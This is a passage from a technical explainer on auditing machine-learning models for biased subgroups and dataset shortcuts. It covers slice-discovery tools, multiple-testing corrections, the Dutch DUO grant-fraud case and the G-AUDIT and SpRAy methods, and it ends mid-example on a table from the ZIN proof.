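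For example, suppose the model misjudges 10% of 10,000 applicants, but 30% of the 500 with a foreign degree and little experience. With α at 0.95, that subgroup scores 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. A subgroup of 100 applicants with an error rate of 40% scores 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 99 = −2.1, so the program leaves it out even though the model misjudges a larger share of it.

SliceLine can skip most combinations because adding a condition never makes a subgroup larger. If only 60 applicants have a foreign degree and the minimum size is 100, no combination that includes a foreign degree can qualify. Adding a condition can't increase a subgroup's total error either. SliceLine can therefore calculate the best score that any narrower version of a subgroup could reach, and skip all the narrower versions if that score would not make the list.

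This makes very large searches possible. Sagadeeva and Boehm ran SliceLine on 192 million records from the advertising company Criteo, with about 76 million distinct attribute values. Only 209 of these values were common enough to consider, and a cluster of computers searched combinations of up to six attributes in under 45 minutes. But the minimum subgroup size that makes the search fast can also exclude a small minority. The default is 1% of the records, which would be 1.9 million here.

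*Looking for Trouble*, by Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, presents DivExplorer, which examines every subgroup above a minimum size. The user chooses a rate, such as the share of unsuitable applicants the model selects. DivExplorer then calculates each subgroup's divergence, which is the subgroup's rate minus the rate for everyone.

One test of DivExplorer used COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 8.8% as high-risk. For African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, the figure was 30.8%, a divergence of 22 percentage points. (ProPublica's figures were much higher, probably because it also counted medium scores as high-risk.) A comparison by race and sex alone would have shown a smaller gap, since the rate for all African-American men was 15.0%. For those with no prior offences, it was 9.7%, close to the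 overall rate.

DivExplorer uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to measure how much each attribute contributes to the gap. It adds the attributes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the gap. In this subgroup, the number of prior offences contributed most, followed by race, and sex contributed little. These results describe where the errors are concentrated but do not prove that any of these attributes caused them.

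An exhaustive search also returns many near-duplicates. On an income dataset, DivExplorer found 4,534 subgroups. It then dropped every subgroup with a condition that changed the false-positive rate by five percentage points or less, which left 40.

Slice Finder, an earlier program described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018), avoids much of this repetition by not dividing a subgroup further once the model performs badly enough on it. This favours large subgroups with short descriptions, but it can hide the source of a problem. To test both programs, Pastor and colleagues built a table of ten yes-or-no attributes and planted errors wherever the first three had the same value. DivExplorer ranked the two correct three-attribute subgroups highest. With its default settings, Slice Finder stopped at six two-attribute subgroups, which mixed affected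 and unaffected rows. It found the correct ones when the researchers set it to search for larger differences.

### Separating real failures from chance

Even if the model were equally accurate for everyone, about 420 of the 8,440 subgroups would look biased by chance at the usual 5% significance level. The number of false alarms in any one search might be far higher or lower, because the subgroups overlap and a few applicants can affect dozens of results.

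The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each subgroup is then tested at a significance level of 0.05 / 8,440, or about 0.000006. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the search below 5%, but it also makes the search miss real failures. In a table of 10,000 applicants, an average three-attribute subgroup has about 156 members. If the model's overall error rate is 10%, a single test would flag such a subgroup when its error rate reached about 15%, but after the correction the rate would have to reach about 21%.

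The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure tolerates some false alarms and limits their expected share among the results. It starts with each subgroup's p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model treated the subgroup like everyone else. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that meets this condition, where k is its position in the list:

p ≤ 0.05 × k / 8,440

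The procedure flags that subgroup and all those before it. The fiftieth p-value only has to be below about 0.0003, fifty times the Bonferroni threshold. The procedure therefore becomes more lenient when the search finds many real failures.

Both methods work best when the auditor knows the number of tests in advance, but an interactive search might stop after ten subgroups or continue to ten thousand. Slice Finder therefore uses α-investing, which starts with a budget for false alarms, draws on it for each test and adds to it after each discovery. Chung and colleagues set the program to use the whole budget on each test instead of keeping some for later tests. This relies on early discoveries, so the program starts with the subgroups that have the shortest descriptions and, among those, the largest.

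Another option is to search one half of the data and test the results on the other half. An auditor who takes the ten worst subgroups from the first half only has to correct for ten tests in the second. This is easy to explain and works with any search method, but it leaves less data for each step. The average subgroup would have only 78 members in the second half, so its error rate would still have to be about 20% to pass the test.

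SliceLine has no formal correction for false discoveries. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that these are unlikely because the program returns a short list of fairly large subgroups, which people then inspect. That is reasonable for large tables but not small ones. Suppose again that the overall error rate is 10%, and a subgroup with a tenth of the rows has an error rate of 15%. Its score is just above 0 whatever the size of the table. In a table of 1,000 rows, any given subgroup of that size has roughly a one in fifteen chance of reaching 15% by luck, so a search of thousands of subgroups will find many that do. In a table of 100,000 rows, such a subgroup would practically never reach 15% by luck.

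DivExplorer calculates a test statistic for each subgroup separately, so the user has to correct for the number of subgroups tested. The COMPAS result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 8,440 tests, because its test statistic is 7.1 and the correction would require about 4.5.

### Clustering without group labels

Clustering can reduce thousands of subgroups to a handful. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, offers a free tool that does this without group labels. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on a real case of discrimination.

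From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a scoring rule to help decide which students to investigate for wrongly claiming a grant for living away from their parents. The rule gave higher scores to students who were younger, lived near their parents or were in vocational education. It contributed to unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration background, although it did not use ethnicity. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

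The tool starts with all students in one cluster. It then repeatedly picks the cluster whose members differ most in the outcome, here whether the rule rated them high-risk, and splits it in two by grouping students with similar attributes. It stops when the clusters would become too small. Holstege and colleagues ran it on 80% of the 2014 data and tested the differences on the remaining 20%, with a Bonferroni correction. It returned three clusters:

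| Typical members | Students | Rated high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The tool produced the first three columns without any data on migration background. The researchers added the last column afterwards, using aggregate figures from the national statistics office. The cluster with the most high-risk ratings also had the largest share of students with a migration background.

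This is encouraging, but large differences in risk ratings were almost inevitable because the tool formed its clusters from education, age and distance, the only attributes the rule used. The auditors already knew from an earlier investigation that the rule affected an ethnic group, but the clusters alone could not have shown this. The three attributes also define only 269 subgroups, which a program like DivExplorer could list in full. Clustering is likely to help more in a table with fifty attributes, although its results are then harder to describe.

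The minimum cluster size also limits which groups the tool can find. Holstege and colleagues considered no minimum below 5,000 students, so a minority of 2,000 could not have appeared as its own cluster. They present the tool as a starting point for human experts, who have to decide whether a difference amounts to discrimination.

### Why a search can't guarantee that it finds everything

Checking attributes one at a time can miss even a large bias. Suppose 1,000 people apply, with 250 women and 250 men from each of groups A and B. The model selects 200 of the women and 50 of the men from group A, and 50 of the women and 200 of the men from group B. The selection rate is 50% for women, men, group A and group B, but 80% for women in group A and 20% for women in group B.

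Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) call this "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They proved that finding such a subgroup in a rich family, such as every combination of any number of attributes, is computationally equivalent to a well-known problem called weak agnostic learning. In that problem, the task is to find a rule that predicts a label slightly better than chance whenever some rule in the family does noticeably better, even if no rule in the family is perfect.

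The two problems are equivalent because a subgroup is also a rule. If a model selects 80% of the women in group A, "a woman in group A" is a useful rule for predicting the model's decision. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance picks out people whom the model selects unusually often or rarely. An efficient audit would therefore solve the learning problem, but no known algorithm solves it efficiently for every dataset, even for simple families of rules.

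The result concerns the worst case, so audits can still be feasible in practice. An auditor can check every subgroup defined by at most three attributes, since even a table with a hundred attributes of four values each has only about 10.4 million of them. Real data are also rarely as difficult as the worst case. Kearns and colleagues suggest using ordinary learning algorithms for audits, because these often succeed on problems that are hard in theory.

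An auditor can confirm a bad subgroup on new data, however the search found it. The result limits what the auditor can conclude when a search that takes shortcuts finds nothing, because a bad subgroup may still exist. A certificate that a model is fair to "all subgroups" should therefore specify which subgroups the auditor checked, and down to what size.

### Finding slices in images and text

Photographs have no columns recording features such as rulers or chest drains, so a search can't combine columns to define subgroups. Most methods instead use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model calculates for each item so that similar items have similar numbers. One widely used method is Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which an auditor could apply to a skin-cancer classifier in three steps.

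First, Domino uses CLIP to calculate an embedding for every photograph. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, can place a photograph of a ruler near the words "a photo of a ruler".

It then looks for groups of photographs that are similar in appearance and in how the classifier handles them. For this it fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups. With z for a photograph's embedding, y for its true label and ŷ for the classifier's prediction, it looks for groups S that maximise:

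Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The outer sum covers the photographs and the inner sum the groups. If the formula contained only embeddings, one group might contain all lesions next to rulers, whether or not they were classified correctly. Adding the labels and predictions encourages a separate group for benign lesions that are next to rulers and misclassified as cancerous. A larger γ gives the errors more weight relative to appearance.

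Finally, Domino describes the group in words. It compares the group's average embedding with the average for its class, then picks from a prepared list the phrase that best matches the difference. If the list has no phrase about rulers, the description will be wrong or vague even when Domino has found the right group.

The same approach works for text, using embeddings of comments or CVs instead of photographs. But it depends heavily on the embedding. Two mammograms that differ only in a few white pixels may have almost identical embeddings, and no clustering method can then separate them.

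### Newer ways to form and explain a slice

The groups Domino finds may not be easy to interpret, and judging whether they are usually takes a person or existing labels. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that needs neither. They link each image to its nearest neighbours by embedding, then count how many of these neighbours are in the same group. If images in a group have six such neighbours on average, the group's compactness is 6. A random collection of errors would have a compactness near 0.

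Their method, MCSD, looks for a slice with both large errors and high compactness. It gives each image a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximises:

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

Here l is the model's error on an image, q is 1 if two images are linked and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much compactness matters. The user decides what share of the dataset the slice may cover. The method only needs errors, so it also works for tasks other than classification, such as detecting cars. But it returns a slice of the chosen size even if the errors have no pattern, so an auditor should check the error rate on new images. The auditor also has to work out what the images have in common.

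*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order by starting with descriptions. The method is designed for models that locate objects in images. A language model first suggests hypotheses about what might make an object hard to detect. A second model, which can process images, describes parts of a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses. One hypothesis is "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

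The image model then estimates how well each object fits each hypothesis, from 0 to 1. GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if the detector's errors become more common as the fit improves. It kept the hypothesis that dumpsters resembling trucks cause errors, but rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. This evidence is observational, since the method compares existing images and does not alter them to see what changes.

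The standard version of this check calculates the trend in many small groups of objects and keeps the steepest. Some groups have as few as five objects, so chance alone can produce a steep trend. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It performed about equally well and would be safer for an audit.

A description can fit the images in a subgroup without explaining why the model gets them wrong. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as a bird's size, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the model's wrong answers, groups the errors by these concepts, and labels each group with the concepts that define it.

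In Waterbirds, a test with pictures of land birds and water birds, most water birds appear on water. The model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone does not explain why it labelled the others as water birds. In one slice, CB-SLICE traced the mistakes to the model wrongly judging birds to be medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds, so this error and a lake in the background together pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

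This explanation is more useful than "land birds on water", but it takes far more preparation. The Waterbirds experiment used 112 existing labels for parts of birds. A company that already uses an ordinary model would also have to train a concept bottleneck model or build one on top of its current model. If no concept covers the cause of a failure, the method can't identify that cause.

### How well the methods recover known failures

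To test a method, researchers need data in which they already know where the model fails. The benchmark dcbench, which accompanied Domino, offers 886 such settings, each with a trained model and a known slice. Some slices break a correlation in the training data, some are rare in it, and others have many wrong labels. The usual measure is precision at ten, the share of the ten images ranked highest in a discovered slice that belong to the known one. Yu and colleagues compared four methods:

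| Method | Broken correlation | Rare | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |

MCSD performed best in every category, but on average four to five of its top ten images did not belong to the known slice. A person viewing all ten might still spot the pattern, or might be misled by the images that did not belong.

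For object detection, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called GESD from about 12,000 images. Three computer-vision researchers examined the errors of five models and defined 42 slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects belonged to each. On the detection slices, GH-ESD reached a precision at ten of 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2, a method that searches combinations of descriptive tags. GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses covered 90% of the known slices, while HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations covered 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses, also judged these matches, so it may have favoured familiar wording.

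Most of GH-ESD's success came from the language model's general knowledge. GH-ESD had a precision of 0.62 when it used only the hypotheses that the language model proposed from a description of the task, and 0.21 when it used only those drawn from the images. Newer language models would probably do better with both kinds of hypothesis, but general knowledge is least likely to help with a peculiarity of one dataset, such as the white pixels in the mammograms.

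### Why planted slices can flatter a method

A benchmark contains slices on which the model is known to fail, and its designers often make them stand out. For GESD, Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' predictions with the correct answers wherever an error fell outside the known slices. This makes scoring cleaner, but a real auditor would have to find the same patterns among all the model's other mistakes. Chung and colleagues planted slices by flipping labels with a probability of 50%, which makes a model's accuracy there no better than guessing, whereas many real biases have a weaker effect.

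Benchmarks built from existing labels can also overlook failures that the labels don't capture, as Yu and colleagues point out. A method could find known slices such as blond men and birds on water, yet miss a scanner fault that nobody has recorded.

The scoring also makes these methods look better than they would in a real audit. On Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues match each known slice to whichever discovered slice fits it best, but an auditor who doesn't know the answer has to pick the right one from as many as twenty. Precision at ten also counts only the ten top-ranked images in a slice. In one of their tests, Domino scored 0.72 on this measure, but only 17% of all the images in its matching slices belonged to the known ones. CB-SLICE scored 0.78, and 70% of the images in its matching slices belonged to the known ones.

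Small changes to a test can matter as much as the choice of method. Zhang and colleagues report a perfect score of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report between 0.53 and 0.72. Konforti's team drew its validation images from the training data, where land birds on water and water birds on land are rare. This may explain part of the difference, because these groups are easier to find in the official validation set, where bird type and background are uncorrelated.

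Testing with planted slices can also make a method look worse than it is. Slice Finder was less accurate when Chung and colleagues added errors to real census data than it was on artificial data. The model may really have performed poorly on some of the subgroups Slice Finder returned, but the scoring counted them as mistakes because nobody had planted them.

Better evidence comes from using a discovered subgroup to improve the model. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with more weight on one such subgroup, images of bicycles partly hidden by people. Its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images. They tested this for only one type of object.

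### Whether people understand what the software finds

DivExplorer describes each subgroup it finds, which makes its results easier to use. Pastor and colleagues trained a model on COMPAS data in which they had marked everyone over 45 with a misdemeanour charge as a reoffender. They then asked 35 computer science students which subgroups the model's errors affected most. Among those who saw DivExplorer's results, 89% named the subgroup or one of its two attributes, compared with 20% of those who saw only examples of correct and incorrect predictions. With about nine students in each group, the percentages are imprecise, but the difference is large.

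People find slices of images harder to interpret. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 slices and asked them where an object-detection model failed. Slices from two discovery algorithms helped somewhat more than a simple baseline, but people still had trouble forming correct hypotheses. In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) cite the study as evidence that even experts' explanations of a slice can be inconsistent or biased.

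VISLIX uses language models to suggest explanations, which users can then edit and test. It also shows the models the area around each mistake, because the cause often lies there. In one example, a car detector mistook three barrels for a car. The wider view showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably caused the error.

Automatic descriptions can also mislead. Konforti and colleagues found that Domino's description of a slice of misclassified women in a dataset of celebrity faces included "man", and another method's description included "native". A developer who believed either could collect the wrong photographs and leave the problem unfixed.

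An auditor can test any description of a slice by collecting new images that fit it. If a skin-cancer model fails on benign lesions next to rulers, it should also make more mistakes on new photographs of such lesions. If it doesn't, the description is wrong, though the model may still have a real weakness on the original slice.

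## Detecting shortcuts in a dataset before and after training

Slice discovery can miss a shortcut because a model that relies on one may make very few mistakes until a hospital uses it on photographs that lack the shortcut. To find a shortcut earlier, an auditor can check the dataset for attributes that reveal the label, or inspect a trained model to see what it relies on.

### How a ruler can come to mean cancer

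ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a dataset of skin photographs from two clinics. One mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general practice with far fewer cases. The clinics used different cameras, and one clinic regularly placed a ruler next to lesions to track their growth.

Suppose the specialist clinic supplied 1,000 photographs, 700 of them malignant, and the general practice supplied 1,000, 50 of them malignant. A model that identifies the specialist clinic's camera and labels all its photographs malignant and the rest benign would be right 82.5% of the time and detect 93% of the cancers, without using any information about the lesions. It would be useless at a third clinic with a different camera, because the camera would no longer indicate which photographs are likely to be malignant.

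Ink marks cause the same problem, because doctors often draw on the skin around suspicious lesions. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a model that produced 40% more false positives when a photograph showed such marks, but doesn't name the study.

### How G-AUDIT scores an attribute

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method for screening a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, developed the method. G-AUDIT scores every recorded attribute on utility, which is how much information the attribute provides about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can recover the attribute from its input data.

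An attribute can act as a shortcut only if it predicts the label and the model can detect it in the photographs. The time of an appointment might predict cancer if a clinic sees urgent cases in the morning, but a model can't use it if the photographs contain no trace of the time. An attribute that is easy to see but equally common in benign and malignant photographs doesn't help the model predict the label.

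With A for the attribute and Y for the label, utility is their mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y), the entropy of the label, measures how uncertain the label is, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. A label that is equally likely to be benign or malignant has an entropy of 1 bit. In the earlier example of manual labelling, rulers appeared in 300 of 1,500 cancer photographs and 75 of 1,500 benign ones. A photograph with a ruler is therefore malignant 80% of the time, and one without a ruler 46% of the time. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.96 bits, so the ruler has a utility of 0.04. If one camera had taken 80% of the cancer photographs and 20% of the benign ones, the camera's utility would be 0.28.

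G-AUDIT rescales these values and corrects them for chance, which matters for attributes with many possible values. A unique file number, for example, would predict every label in the dataset perfectly but would not help predict the label of a new photograph.

To measure detectability, G-AUDIT trains a second model to predict the attribute from the photograph. It splits the dataset into several parts, trains on all but one and predicts the attribute for the photographs in the remaining part. It repeats this until every photograph has a prediction, Â, from a model that did not train on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the attribute's true and predicted values, MI(A; Â).

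The label can distort this score. If rulers are more common next to cancers, a model can guess that there is a ruler because the lesion looks malignant, even if it can't see the ruler. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method, demonstrated this with an artefact that did not exist. They left the photographs unchanged and made up labels for the artefact that correlated with malignancy. Models predicted these labels well above chance. The solution is to measure how much the prediction reveals about the attribute among photographs with the same diagnosis:

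CMI(A; Â | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

By this measure, the imaginary artefact's detectability was statistically indistinguishable from zero. G-AUDIT does the same by training separate models on the benign and malignant photographs.

This correction is appropriate when the label affects the data, as a disease affects how a lesion looks. When the data affect the label, the correction can create a relationship that isn't there. Suppose injuries and infections are unrelated but both can kill. Among patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had an infection, so the two conditions appear related. G-AUDIT therefore leaves out the correction in such cases, and an auditor who doesn't know which case applies can calculate the result with and without it.

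### Estimating the worst case

A utility of 0.05 means little to most doctors or developers. G-AUDIT has an optional calibration step that estimates how much damage a shortcut of a given utility could do:

1. Add an artificial mark, such as a watermark in a fixed position, to every malignant photograph and to no benign one.
2. Reverse this for a random share of the photographs, which lowers the mark's utility to the desired level.
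3. Train a model on these photographs.
4. Test the model on new photographs with the same relationship between mark and label, and again on photographs where every benign lesion has the mark and no malignant one does.
5. Repeat for other levels of utility.

The difference between the two test results is the estimated worst-case loss. Drenkow and colleagues measure it in AUC, the probability that the model gives a random malignant photograph a higher score than a random benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

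Even weak shortcuts can greatly reduce a model's performance. If half the photographs are malignant, a mark with a utility of 0.05 matches the label on only about 63% of them. In the test on skin photographs, marks with about this utility lowered the AUC by roughly 0.2 in the worst case. The loss would usually be smaller in a real hospital, where the relationship between an attribute and the label is unlikely to reverse completely and most attributes are harder to detect than a watermark.

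Pavlak and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict which attributes harm a model. They added artefacts to skin photographs in 36 combinations of artefact and strength of bias, and their test classified 32 as visible. The other four involved very light image compression, which changed the models' AUC by only 0.0003 on average. Among artefacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger drops in performance. This is good evidence that the two scores measure something relevant, although the researchers planted all the artefacts themselves.

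### Results on three medical datasets

Drenkow and colleagues first applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. They excluded photographs with missing attributes. The label was whether the lesion was malignant.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
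| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions have nothing to do with cancer, but they can indicate which clinic or camera produced a photograph. The models could recover the original dimensions even though the researchers had resized every image to the same size, so the photographs must have contained other traces of their origin.

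Skin colour was fairly easy to detect in ISIC 2019 but gave no information about the diagnosis. A model trained on the dataset could still work better on some skin colours than on others. For example, if a dataset of this size had only fifty photographs of dark skin, skin colour would have almost no utility, but a model could do badly on dark skin. An auditor has to compare error rates across skin colours to detect this.

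The second dataset contained 5,201 short passages from medical records, labelled for whether doctors had used stigmatising language. The three tasks concerned the patient's credibility, compliance with treatment, and appearance or demeanour. For the last two, the medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model could therefore identify the specialty from its vocabulary and base its predictions on how often doctors in that specialty use such language. This could still lead to differences by race or sex, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

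The third test used 34,386 intensive-care records with 40 features, and the task was to predict which patients would die. Many of the most detectable attributes recorded that a measurement, such as the patient's temperature, was missing. If a hospital orders a blood test only for its sickest patients, a missing result predicts survival there, but not at a hospital that tests everybody. For some attributes, the estimated worst-case loss was again as high as 0.2 AUC.

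Ventilator use was also highly detectable, but it is a real sign of severe illness, so a model can legitimately use it. G-AUDIT can't distinguish such signs from shortcuts, so a doctor has to review the ranking and decide which attributes a model should be allowed to use.

### Attributes that nobody recorded

G-AUDIT can only rank attributes that somebody recorded. The X-ray datasets had no column for chest drains, although Drenkow and colleagues write that G-AUDIT would automatically detect such problems. The ISIC ranking likewise omits rulers and ink marks. Pavlak and colleagues could include both in their 2023 audit of another skin dataset because other researchers had published labels for them. Among attributes without clinical relevance, they considered the source of the photographs the greatest concern, followed by skin type, rulers and ink marks.

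However, a recorded attribute can lead an auditor to an unrecorded one. The ISIC attributes did not include the camera, but the image dimensions pointed to it. Similarly, if the hospital had recorded the year of each mammogram, the year would probably have had a high utility, and G-AUDIT might have led someone to the white pixels. Technical details such as dates, file sizes and device names are therefore worth keeping, even if they seem irrelevant.

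### Clustering a trained model's heatmaps

An auditor can inspect a trained model without any recorded attributes. Heatmaps show which parts of an image contributed to a prediction, but a few of them prove little, because a model may use a shortcut on some images and not on others. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's body language.)

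SpRAy first calculates a heatmap for each image with a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. This starts with the model's output and divides it among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed. It then does the same for the next layer, and so on down to the pixels. With z_ij for the contribution of unit i to unit j, the relevance of unit i is:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

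If a unit has a relevance of 10 and the two units below it contributed 3 and 1, those two units receive relevances of 7.5 and 2.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the model's output.

SpRAy then shrinks the heatmaps and compares them. One common measure of the similarity between two heatmaps, h₁ and h₂, is:

exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖² / 2σ²)

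The similarity score is 1 for identical heatmaps and approaches 0 as they become more different, with σ setting how quickly it falls. Spectral clustering links similar heatmaps into a network and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Each group may represent a different way the model reaches its decisions.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) applies SpRAy to a model that recognises handwritten digits. Half of the zeros in the dataset were red, and all other digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros into two clear clusters, one where the model relied on colour and one where it relied on shape.

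A person can now look at a few images from each cluster instead of thousands of heatmaps, but still has to work out what each cluster means. In a well-known case, a model recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. A heatmap can show that the corner mattered, but someone has to look at the picture to see the tag and know that it has nothing to do with horses. With skin lesions, a cluster of heatmaps that highlight the lesion's edge could mean that the model relies on an irregular border, which is a real warning sign, or on a circle of ink.

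The auditor also has to judge how many clusters to use, a choice that *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes as critical. With too few, a rare shortcut disappears into a larger group, and with too many, the auditor has to interpret several versions of the same pattern. Averaging the heatmaps in each cluster can make the clusters easier to interpret. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) does this for brain scans, where the shortcut came from software that removes the skull from the image.

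Heatmaps are less useful when a shortcut overlaps with the object. If a camera gives the whole photograph a blue tint, the heatmap may highlight the lesion whether the model uses the lesion's colour or its shape. SpRAy can work with relevance scores from deeper layers, which often separate such features better, but people can't read those scores as pictures.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on small datasets in which nearly every image contained the expected combination of shortcut and label. It performed poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size. These conditions are common in medicine, where data are scarce. Still, apart from manual annotation, they knew of no broadly suitable alternative for labelling which images contain a shortcut.

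They also inspected models by changing an image slightly until the model changed its answer. One of their models had to recognise smiles in photographs where a bold watermark usually accompanied a smile. To turn "not smiling" into "smiling", the software sometimes left the mouth alone and made the watermark bolder, which showed that the model was relying on the watermark. A correction method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation uses these altered images. An expert judges whether the person in each one is really smiling, and the misleading images are added to the training data with the correct label. This was the most consistently effective of the correction methods they compared. It needs no group labels, but it does need someone to judge the altered images, although a second model can replace the expert in large experiments.

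### Searching collections without labels

Most text and images that companies use to train large models come from the web and have no attribute columns. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) propose a way to examine how such collections represent people. The auditor first looks at who is in the data, using signs such as pronouns, names of social groups or faces. The auditor then looks at what else is in the data, such as topics, sexual content and source websites, and finally checks which content appears with which people.

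Díaz and colleagues tried this on C4, a large collection of web text. They listed the words most strongly associated with terms for old age, which occurred about 110,000 times. For "elderly", these words included "dementia", "alzheimer" and "frail". The most common topics included medical literature, retirement and assisted living.

This analysis partly measures bias and partly discovers it. The researchers chose age because earlier work had found age bias in AI, but they didn't have to guess that dementia would be on the list. An auditor could run the same analysis for hundreds of groups, but someone would then have to read hundreds of lists. Díaz and colleagues warn that running every possible comparison would produce too many results to manage. They expect most users to start from biases that others have already documented.

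Google's Know Your Data is a tool for exploring image datasets, and WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?") counts and searches for text in large collections. Lists of the most frequent websites, phrases or duplicated documents are better for discovery than phrase searches, because they can include things an auditor would never have thought to search for.

For images, and for many questions about text, another model has to infer missing attributes, such as a person's apparent age or a document's topic. That model can have its own biases. If it mistakes older women for younger ones, for example, the audit would undercount older women. Under the SoUnD framework, auditors therefore record whether each result comes directly from the data or from a model's prediction.

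### An agent that chooses the tests

Tables are easier to analyse, but users have to know which statistical test suits which columns. *BIASINSPECTOR* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model chooses the tests. A user uploads a table and asks a question, such as whether insurance type influences how medical resources are allocated. The system prepares the data, runs suitable tests and writes a report with charts and recommendations. It can choose from 25 ready-made detection tools or write code for other methods from a library of 100. A second language model, the adviser, reviews the plans and results.

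Li and colleagues tested the system on 100 tasks from five datasets. For each task, it had to rate the bias on a five-level scale from "most balanced" to "most biased". With x for its rating and y for the reference rating, the score for a task was:

(1 − |x − y| / 4) × 100%

With the language model GPT-4o, BIASINSPECTOR scored 77.5% on average, and 76.5% without the adviser. An agent with the same tools but a simpler design scored 67.7%, and one without the detection tools scored 60.6%. With Llama 3.3 70B, the full system scored 72.0%.

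The 77.5% score means that the system's ratings were off by 0.9 levels on average, not that 77.5% of them were correct. If all five levels were equally common among the reference ratings, a program that always chose the middle level would score 70%. The reference ratings are also debatable, because the researchers calculated them with five metrics for each type of data and took the most severe result. The test therefore mostly measures whether an agent reaches the same conclusion as the researchers' scripts.

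Newer language models would probably do better, but the tasks would still be to measure bias in features, or combinations of features, that the researchers had selected for their potential demographic bias. BIASINSPECTOR is useful because it lets people who can't program run such checks, but the results don't show whether it would find a bias that nobody had asked about.

### Why data alone can't identify the shortcut

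An auditor who finds a predictive feature also has to determine whether it is a shortcut. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that this is impossible from the features and labels alone.

Their proof includes a small numerical example that can be applied to skin lesions. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 photographs of lesions, half of which doctors diagnosed as malignant. Each lesion may have an irregular border, a blue tint, both or neither. A feature matches the diagnosis if it is present on a malignant lesion or absent from a benign one.

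| | Tint matches | Tint doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| **Border matches** | 6,375 | 1,125 |
| **Border doesn't match** | 2,125 | 375 |

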